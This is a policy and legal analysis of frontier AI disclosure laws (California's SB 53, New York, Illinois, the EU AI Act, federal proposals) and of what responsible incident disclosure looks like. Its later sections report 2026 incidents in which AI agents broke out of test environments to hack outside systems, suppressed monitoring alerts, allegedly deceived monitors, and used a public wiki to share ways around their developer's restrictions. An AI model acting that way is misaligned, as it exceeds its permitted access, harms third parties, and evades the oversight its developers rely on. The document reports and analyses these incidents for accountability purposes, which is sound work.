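Polls offer only limited guidance. The Illinois poll that found 90 percent against liability exemptions came from the Secure AI Project, which opposes SB 3444. A national survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI, as Hendrix reports. That suggests broad support for stricter rules, but it doesn't directly measure views on lawsuits. Pollsters could learn more by asking people whether they would give up the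 right to sue a careless developer in return for a published safety report, and whether an independent audit of the report would change their answer.

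## The case for requiring disclosure by statute, with its own penalties

A legislature can require developers to publish what they know about critical risks without changing what victims can recover. The statute would list what each company must disclose, and the state would fine companies that stay silent or lie. Victims would still sue under ordinary tort law.

Supporters of a disclosure statute think disclosure is too important to depend on lawsuits. A company that hides an alarming test result owes nothing in tort until somebody gets hurt, and by then it is too late to warn them. A plaintiff who sues for failure to warn also has to identify someone who would have acted on the warning. A state enforcing a disclosure statute only has to show that the company failed to publish required information or published something false, without proving injury or causation.

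Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) from a group of experts after he vetoed an AI safety bill. The report draws a lesson from the tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Lawsuits forced the industry to release millions of internal documents only in the 1990s, about four decades after scientists linked smoking to cancer.

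### California's SB 53

California based SB 53 on that report, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that had revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold only has to publish a short report when it releases the model, with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The public can learn little about catastrophic risk from these facts.

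A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

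The law sets no minimum standard for the framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, it only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore publish a weak framework, but it would have to follow whatever it published. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into rules the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

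When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, its transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company would have to publish a summary of that result. The company apparently would not have to include tests it ran outside its framework.

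The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from these models, normally every three months, and the office keeps the summary confidential.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event:

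1. someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury; or
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke deception.

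Legislators narrowed the definition late in the process, mainly by requiring actual harm. If someone stole a copy of a company's most dangerous model, the first duty would not apply until somebody was hurt.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The exception for honest mistakes covers only statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely believed its filters blocked nearly all weapons requests, but had never tested them, would probably fail the reasonableness requirement.

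The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law does not specify whether a report that is 60 days late counts as one violation or sixty. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. One million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that could owe it. If publishing a bad test result would delay a release and cost $80 million, a fine of that size would not persuade a company to publish, even if the company were certain to be caught. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law, but AGORA's copy of the text contains no fine for doing so.

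Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, but SB 53 lets some employees sue over retaliation. It protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it may not help an outside tester who finds that a system card is false.

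### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. The table shows the main differences. Its Illinois entries draw on *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Subject | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits required from 1 January 2028 |
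| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Registration | Large developers register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Large developers file ownership and contact details with the state emergency management agency and share its costs |
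| Independent audit | None | Every year; the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy |
| Following federal rules instead | Allowed, as in California | Allowed, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits |

The New York legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, as ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) reported before the governor signed the bill. California and New York both cut their maximum fines to a tenth of what legislators earlier proposed or passed.

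According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, these laws, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, reflect an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them.

### Checking what companies publish

SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification, although Californian officials call their approach "trust but verify". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement.

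*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), defends the law as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may be wrong by the time they apply, but waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. If companies must disclose how they manage risks, legislators will know more when they write the next law. But the report argues that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the issue, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

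John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Bailey values these laws for holding developers to their safety commitments. That is a real gain, but a company chooses its own commitments and can weaken them later if it publishes a justification.

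Illinois's audits partly address the complaint about verification. The auditor must understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. However, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, so a developer whose framework promised very little could pass.

### The free speech objection

Developers might also argue that these laws violate the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. xAI made that argument against a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI also claimed in its December 2025 complaint that the law destroyed trade secrets.

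American courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are more suspicious of laws that make a company give an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that what makes a model catastrophically dangerous is also a matter of opinion. That argument seems weaker against a duty to report a test result or the theft of a model. SB 53 also lets companies withhold trade secrets.

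### Enforcement so far

No enforcement action under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied it and said the safeguards were required only when a model combined those abilities with long-range autonomy. The dispute shows that compliance with the law may depend on the wording of a framework that the company wrote itself.

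The Hugging Face incident led to a much larger case. In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). By November, Bonta's office was complaining that the company had not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

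Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published since the incident.

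News coverage of the suit does not mention a claim under SB 53, and the remedies may help explain why. SB 53 offers only a capped fine. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

SB 53's definitions also fit the attack poorly. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, which rules out two of the four kinds of incident, and the harm was far below the threshold for a catastrophe, which rules out a third. The state could argue that the attack was the fourth kind, since Bonta says OpenAI's models tried to deceive their monitors, but it would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements might be more useful. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its testing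 took place under strict controls and constant oversight. If that was false, the state could argue that OpenAI had misled people about how it managed catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could answer that its statements were reasonable at the time.

The suit also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, along with its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Yet he also blames OpenAI's lack of transparency for the fact that nobody knows the full extent of the danger.

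### What a breach means for a victim's lawsuit

A disclosure statute can help victims even if they cannot sue under it. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and Illinois legislators expressly ruled out private suits under SB 315. But a victim suing for ordinary negligence can still point out that the company broke the law.

In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption that the defendant was careless. The plaintiff must show that the violation caused the injury, that the injury was of the kind the law was meant to prevent, and that the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

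Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every model before release. The company skips the test for one model to meet a deadline, and an attacker uses that model to make a toxin that kills 60 people. SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so the victims' families could argue that skipping the test broke a law meant to protect the public from such attacks. They would still have to prove that the biologists would probably have found the weakness, and that the company would then have fixed it. If the company had only published its framework three weeks late, the families could hardly claim that the delay caused the deaths.

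The company would answer that SB 53 is meant to inform people, not to prevent injuries, and that only the attorney general can enforce it. It is hard to predict how a court would rule. The legislature's findings mention protecting the public, and the act says its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Both points help the families.

The same breach could be stronger proof of negligence in one state than in another. New York courts treat the violation of a state statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence in itself, though the plaintiff still has to prove causation. In Illinois, violating a safety law is strong evidence of negligence, but a company can try to show that it still acted reasonably. Neither state's courts have applied these rules to a frontier AI law, and a company would probably argue that a duty to publish is not a safety rule.

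Compliance gives a developer limited protection. SB 53 does not relieve anyone of duties under other law, so a company that meets every requirement can still lose a negligence suit. A jury might also not find compliance very persuasive, because it shows only that the company wrote a plan and followed it.

These laws may also help victims get evidence. In California and Illinois, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, so a court could order the company to produce it. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that exemption alone does not prevent a judge from ordering the company to hand over its copy.

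### SB 1047 and the protocol as evidence of care

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have connected publication to liability more directly, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before starting to train a model above the threshold, publish a redacted copy, and give the attorney general access to the full one. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a duty that SB 53 doesn't contain.

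The final text told courts how to use the protocol when they judged whether a developer had taken that care. They were to consider four things, none of them conclusive:

1. the quality of the protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer had followed it;
3. whether it was worse than, similar to or better than the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models; and
4. how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

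A good protocol would therefore have partly protected a developer, but a developer with a poor one would have been hurt by it even after following every word. Under SB 53, a company can't be fined merely because its framework is poor. As with Ramakrishnan's proposal about precautions, the comparison with other developers would have given careful companies a reason to publish their protocols. It might also have encouraged companies to copy one another's, which would help only if the leading protocol was good.

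In July 2024, Anthropic suggested that courts should consider the quality of a company's protocol when judging how much care it took. California later adopted a similar rule for audits in SB 813.

SB 1047 also had larger penalties. If a violation led to serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for repeat offences. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million.

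In his veto message, Newsom said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. But the coverage of SB 53, which he signed a year later, also depends on model size. The main difference between the two bills is probably how much they require of developers.

### The European Union's fines

The EU AI Act imposes duties directly on the companies behind general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can add other models. Article 55 requires these companies to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

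Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so under the European system the regulator learns much more than the public does.

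Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, far more than California's $1 million.

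When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments the company made under the code. If two companies failed to report a serious incident, but one had signed the code and built a reporting system that broke down, the signatory could ask for a smaller fine. The article does not specify how large the reduction should be, or whether a broken commitment could increase the fine. The failed Illinois bill SB 3444 would have let developers use similar European commitments to gain immunity from lawsuits. In Europe, such commitments can reduce a company's fine but do not remove a victim's claim.

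A developer's breach of the AI Act could also help victims in court, because the new Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if it did not comply with a relevant safety rule. A victim could argue that the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks is such a rule, though a company's failure to file a report would probably not be enough to trigger the presumption.

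The reporting duty has gaps. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute suggests that uncertainty about which incidents the law covers may partly explain this.

### The proposals in Congress

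Several federal proposals would replace the state disclosure laws with national ones. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, from the office of Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who also drafted the bill on suits over AI agents. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three tiers of developer, with duties that increase with revenue and spending. A company with only $50 million in revenue would not meet California's revenue test, but it could count as large under the FRONTIER Act if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

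Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms from a Reuters report in September, when the senators had not yet released a text.

Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts.

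| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Frameworks, transparency reports and redacted audits | Not reported | Safety plans and reports on new models |
| Outside checks | Annual audits for large developers; continuous review by a licensed body for the very largest | Under negotiation | Regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
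| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | Not reported | Not reported |
| Power to stop a model | The commerce secretary can issue a temporary order | The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in court | The Commerce Department must ask a federal judge |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

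Because fines under the FRONTIER Act would accrue daily, a company that kept a required report secret for a year could face penalties of up to $365 million, far more than the $80 million that a delayed release might have cost. State attorneys general who joined the federal scheme could also sue for these fines, so although California would lose its own statute, it could help enforce a stronger federal one.

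The FRONTIER Act would also require the government to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The licensed bodies would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This goes well beyond disclosure, and the judgement would be difficult because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic.

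The FRONTIER Act preserves state laws of general application, so victims' ordinary claims should survive it. Victims could no longer rely on a breach of SB 53, but they could probably use a breach of the federal statute in much the same way. A state law that added damages specifically for hiding catastrophic risks would be more vulnerable to preemption, since a court might treat it as another disclosure rule.

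The Senate draft could affect lawsuits more than either of the others. If Congress created a duty of care, courts would have to decide whether victims could sue over a breach, and whether a company that had satisfied the government had also met the duty. Until the senators publish a text, nobody can say whether the bill would help victims or block their claims.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that laws covering only a few frontier companies may be necessary but will not solve the technology industry's other problems. They want a new expert agency with wider powers. As an example of what the government does without laws for frontier companies, they describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal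 negotiations. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to give reasons for such an order and send it to Congress, and the company could challenge it in court.

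## What counts as responsible disclosure

Before a court or regulator can reward disclosure or punish silence, it has to be able to tell a useful disclosure from a generic warning. For example, "Our models may present biological risks" is true of almost every frontier model, and a company could print it in every system card without making anyone safer. Existing statutes and bills mostly list the subjects a developer must cover but don't specify how well it must cover them.

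A workable standard would consider what the developer disclosed, to whom and when, and whether the disclosure was accurate, kept up to date and verifiable by outsiders. Software engineers and biologists have debated most of these questions for decades, and a series of incidents with AI agents in 2026 provided some test cases.

### What a useful disclosure contains

Suppose a developer finds that its new model is good at breaking into computer networks. A useful public statement might read:

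> In tests, the model broke into 11 of 30 practice networks that resembled a small hospital's. With our filters switched on, testers still got it to break into 2 of the 30. Nobody was defending the practice networks, so the model may do worse against a real hospital. Hospitals should install outstanding security updates before we release the model on 3 March.

In a responsible disclosure, the company explains what the danger is, how it knows, how sure it is, how much danger remains after the safeguards, and what to do about it. A company that wrote only that it had "tested extensively for cyber misuse" and was "confident in its safeguards" would not give readers this information, even if it had run the same tests as a company that did.

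The result with filters (2) shows what a customer could do on release day, while the result without them (11) shows what could happen if someone stole the weights or found a way around the filters. A company that publishes only the lower number hides how much it depends on its filters.

Developers can easily leave out uncertainty when they report test results, especially when a test found nothing. If 20 volunteers try to misuse a model and all fail, the developer may want to report that the model gives no meaningful help, but the test can't confidently rule out a success rate as high as 14 percent. At that rate, a group of 20 would still have no successes about one time in twenty. With 300 attempts and no successes, the equivalent rate falls to 1 percent. Readers can work this out only if the developer publishes the number of attempts.

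### Accuracy and updates

A statement can mislead even if everything in it is true. For example, a developer might report that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with weapons after testing only undisguised requests. Many readers would assume that the model refuses determined attackers just as often.

After one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026, the company wrote to the agency responsible for the portal that its review had "found no evidence" that the model accessed patient-level records, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This wording was more careful than an assurance that the records were safe, which would have claimed more than OpenAI could know. The agency could also see what OpenAI had looked for, and it then checked its own logs.

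A company can also exaggerate a danger, perhaps because a model that is too dangerous to release sounds impressive to investors. Readers who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning. Whether a statement overstates or understates the danger, a court should judge it by what the developer knew at the time, since a reasonable estimate can turn out to be wrong.

Accurate statements also go out of date. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). It could announce its involvement quickly because it didn't try to explain everything at once.

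A developer would fail this test if it gave a model control of laboratory equipment without updating its biology assessment, or if it rewrote the assessment without saying so. Old versions should stay online with their dates, because a court may need to know what the company was telling people on the day of an attack.

### Outside checking

Readers cannot check a developer's claim that "leading external experts reviewed our safeguards" unless they know who reviewed them, what the experts could see, who chose the questions and whether the developer could edit the answers.

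The Hugging Face investigation came closer to passing. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. But outsiders can investigate only the incidents they know about. In May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it as a message board for sharing ways around the company's restrictions. According to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026), two outside researchers found the edits in late August by searching the open web.

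In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, complained that OpenAI had kept this episode out of METR and Redwood's investigation. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports OpenAI's position that the wiki activity had nothing to do with the Hugging Face breach and didn't belong in a report about it. That is a fair reason to leave the episode out of the report, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the investigation, since METR and Redwood were studying why agents had begun to communicate without permission and the wiki was an earlier example.

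### Candour and information hazards

More detail makes a disclosure easier to check, but it can also help an attacker. The danger that publishing a true fact helps someone cause harm is called an information hazard.

Biologists faced this problem in 2011, when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended that journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its advice, and the journals published both. The original plan was difficult partly because governments had no workable system for passing the missing details to the scientists and health officials who had good reason to see them.

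The argument for disclosure is that defenders can't prepare for a danger they don't know about, and that a capable attacker may discover it anyway. Secrecy also means that only the company can judge whether it is being careful enough. But a company can't take back instructions for causing harm once it has published them, and the harm done by one malicious reader may outweigh the benefit to a thousand careful ones.

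The strength of each argument depends on what defenders can do with the detail. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that AI researchers should be wary of adopting publication norms from computer security. Software vendors can usually patch a flaw once they know about it, but no comparable fix exists for weaknesses in the human immune system.

Developers can more easily warn about a risk without helping people cause harm if they separate warnings from instructions. The finding that a model helped untrained people plan a dangerous procedure is a warning, while the questions those people asked and the mistakes the model corrected are closer to instructions. A health ministry deciding whether to stockpile masks needs the warning but has little use for the instructions.

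Even warning the public that a model has a dangerous capability carries some risk, because it tells an attacker which model to try. The attacker gains little from knowing this if the model's filters work, and if they don't, the developer's mistake is releasing the model rather than issuing the warning. A developer that thinks it would be unsafe to admit what its model can do should probably not offer the model to the public.

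This reasoning doesn't help with a model whose weights are already public. The developer can't add a filter to other people's copies, and an announcement might prompt attackers to download one. The developer would have to tell officials first and give them time to prepare. But it couldn't wait for a fix before telling the public, because there may never be one, and hospitals and DNA suppliers would remain unaware of the danger in the meantime.

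### Telling different people different things

Under tiered disclosure, the public learns that a risk exists and how serious it is, while officials and vetted experts receive the technical detail. Much of the idea comes from Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024). *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a similar approach called "differential disclosure".

Under their plan, companies would report to government bodies, other developers and independent experts. All three would receive test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, descriptions of safeguards and reports of incidents, including near misses. Only governments would receive details of how a company trains its models. A company could also limit the most sensitive findings to particular government bodies. For example, it might share a result with a biosecurity agency but not with a trade department.

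Kolt and colleagues would let other developers receive information only if they contributed their own. This stops companies from learning about their competitors' problems while hiding their own. But although Kolt and colleagues expect strong information security from officials and experts, they require only reciprocity from rival developers, so a company with poor security could qualify simply by reporting.

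The plan also protects training methods from rivals more strictly than it protects evidence of dangerous capabilities. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would have commercial reasons to want that. There is also a safety reason, since a description of how one company trained a model on biology could show another company how to give its own model the same abilities.

The general public isn't one of the recipients in Kolt and colleagues' plan. They assume that companies will keep publishing system cards, and they would have the companies send copies to the government. Their plan therefore needs an additional tier for the public, who would have to trust the people in the other tiers to do their job. Officials could help by publishing a short notice confirming that they have received the full results and saying whether they consider the company's summary fair.

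Responsible disclosure requires getting the information to the right person within the right organisation. OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion to the responsible agency, Services Australia, by emailing its address for tip-offs from the public. Information Age reports that the email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning and that nobody noticed it until the agency's daily check of the mailbox on Friday afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI has staff in Australia who could have telephoned the agency's security chief or the national cyber authorities.

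### What software disclosure can teach

OpenAI's email looked like a routine notice from a security researcher. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software tells the vendor privately, gives it time to write a patch, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to reporting the flaws it finds to vendors and open-source maintainers.

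The custom fits the Medicare case badly because OpenAI's own agent had broken in. An agency that hears about a flaw needs to repair it, but after an intrusion it also needs to search for damage, preserve evidence, consider calling the police and tell its minister. OpenAI did explain that its model had read files on the server, but it called this a "security vulnerability" and sent the report to the mailbox for vulnerabilities.

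Coordinated disclosure also works because the researcher and the vendor are separate parties. A vendor that ignores a report knows that the researcher will eventually publish it. When a developer finds a danger in its own model, nobody outside the company can threaten to publish the finding. A statutory deadline could create similar pressure, as could a contract that lets outside testers publish their main conclusion after 90 days, whether or not the developer has finished its repairs.

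An agreed delay in disclosure can last longer than necessary. The Australian agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. That request made sense while the portal was still vulnerable. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, and the public heard about the breach nine days later. Staff were still checking logs, which may justify part of the wait, but a government can also want time to prepare for embarrassing news.

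### Redactions

Frontier AI laws let developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. A company could use those exceptions to produce a report like this:

> We tested the model on [redacted] with [redacted] participants. The results were [redacted]. We consider the remaining risk acceptable.

Each of the three gaps in the disclosure might have a legitimate explanation. The missing text could be the name of a dangerous organism, part of a confidential method, and a result that competitors would like to see. Without it, the disclosure contains only the company's favorable opinion of itself.

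A security redaction is justified if the public doesn't need the detail and the developer can name the harm that publishing it would do. A developer can therefore withhold the exact wording that got past a filter, but not the fact that testers got past it, because customers and officials need that fact to judge how far to rely on the filter.

Kolt and colleagues give a sensible example of how to protect trade secrets, in which an incident report describes the dangerous use but omits the model's design, training methods, computing power and data. By the same reasoning, a company should rarely be able to claim that the size of a danger is a trade secret, because a competitor can't copy a model by learning that a third of volunteers managed to misuse it. Nor should a company withhold such a figure just because it is embarrassing.

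The developer should also state what kind of information it removed and why, and give the full version to an official or auditor who can object to the removal. It should restore the information once the reason for removing it no longer applies. If the information describes a trick that defeats a filter, that may be well after the developer has fixed its own model, because the trick may still work on other developers' models.

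A court could then read the redacted version. If readers can't tell from it what the danger is, how good the evidence is or how much risk remains, the company has not informed the public, even if it can justify every redaction. It might still deserve credit for giving officials the full version.

### How quickly developers spoke in 2026

None of the incidents in the table came near the thresholds in frontier AI laws, but they show how developers behave when their models endanger someone else.

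| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected heard from it | When the public heard | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July (it could reach only two) | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before September | Not reported | 4 September | Two outside researchers, through Reuters |
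| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July | Date not reported | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, with Google's confirmation |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, Australian time | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's part) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

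Anthropic's conduct was best after it learned of the intrusions. It began searching its old test transcripts two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and identified all three intrusions the next day. The earliest dated back to April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, so the company had failed to notice it for about three months, which reflects badly on its monitoring but not on its candour.

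OpenAI also responded quickly to the Hugging Face incident after making the connection on 20 July. However, in late May one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. The staff who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. A rule that measured a company's response time only from when senior managers understood a problem would reward companies whose staff don't share information.

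In the Medicare case, OpenAI had a record of the intrusion by 12 August and wrote to the agency 29 days later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A company still checking the facts has good reason to word its notice cautiously, but OpenAI could have sent a cautious notice in August. The portal stayed online and vulnerable until the agency acted on the September email.

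Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found activity involving several Australian government websites and said its models "took actions we did not intend". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google told the three affected companies and federal authorities but not the public. The security firm Irregular, which ran the test, had alerted Google in late July, and Google confirmed the intrusions only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google said the intrusions did no harm and compared them to a "bug bounty". A bug bounty is a reward that a company offers to researchers who find flaws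 in its systems, but these companies hadn't invited Gemini to look for any.

Google also argued that the incidents didn't count as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, because the model stopped each time it identified the target as real (Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). If so, that was reassuring, and outsiders would have learned something useful by examining the evidence. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Its silence had made it look more careful than competitors that had disclosed theirs.

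OpenAI defended itself over the wiki incident by saying it had already described similar behaviour in its publications. It also conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" (full statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Stan's criticism is that OpenAI published categories of risk but withheld the instances. A reader who knows that agents sometimes use the internet in unintended ways still doesn't know that they kept up a message board on a stranger's website for weeks while working on ordinary research tasks. The European reporting rules might not have helped, since they don't clearly cover an incident without measurable harm (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

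On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases along with a new disclosure policy. It had discovered some of them on 25 May (Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*), 114 days earlier. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", partly because it often waited until it had several cases to publish together (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

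Under its new policy, OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, and Fried and Sabin give no time limit for them. These are the cases that somebody outside the company most needs to know about. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, which would solve much of the problem if it did so routinely.

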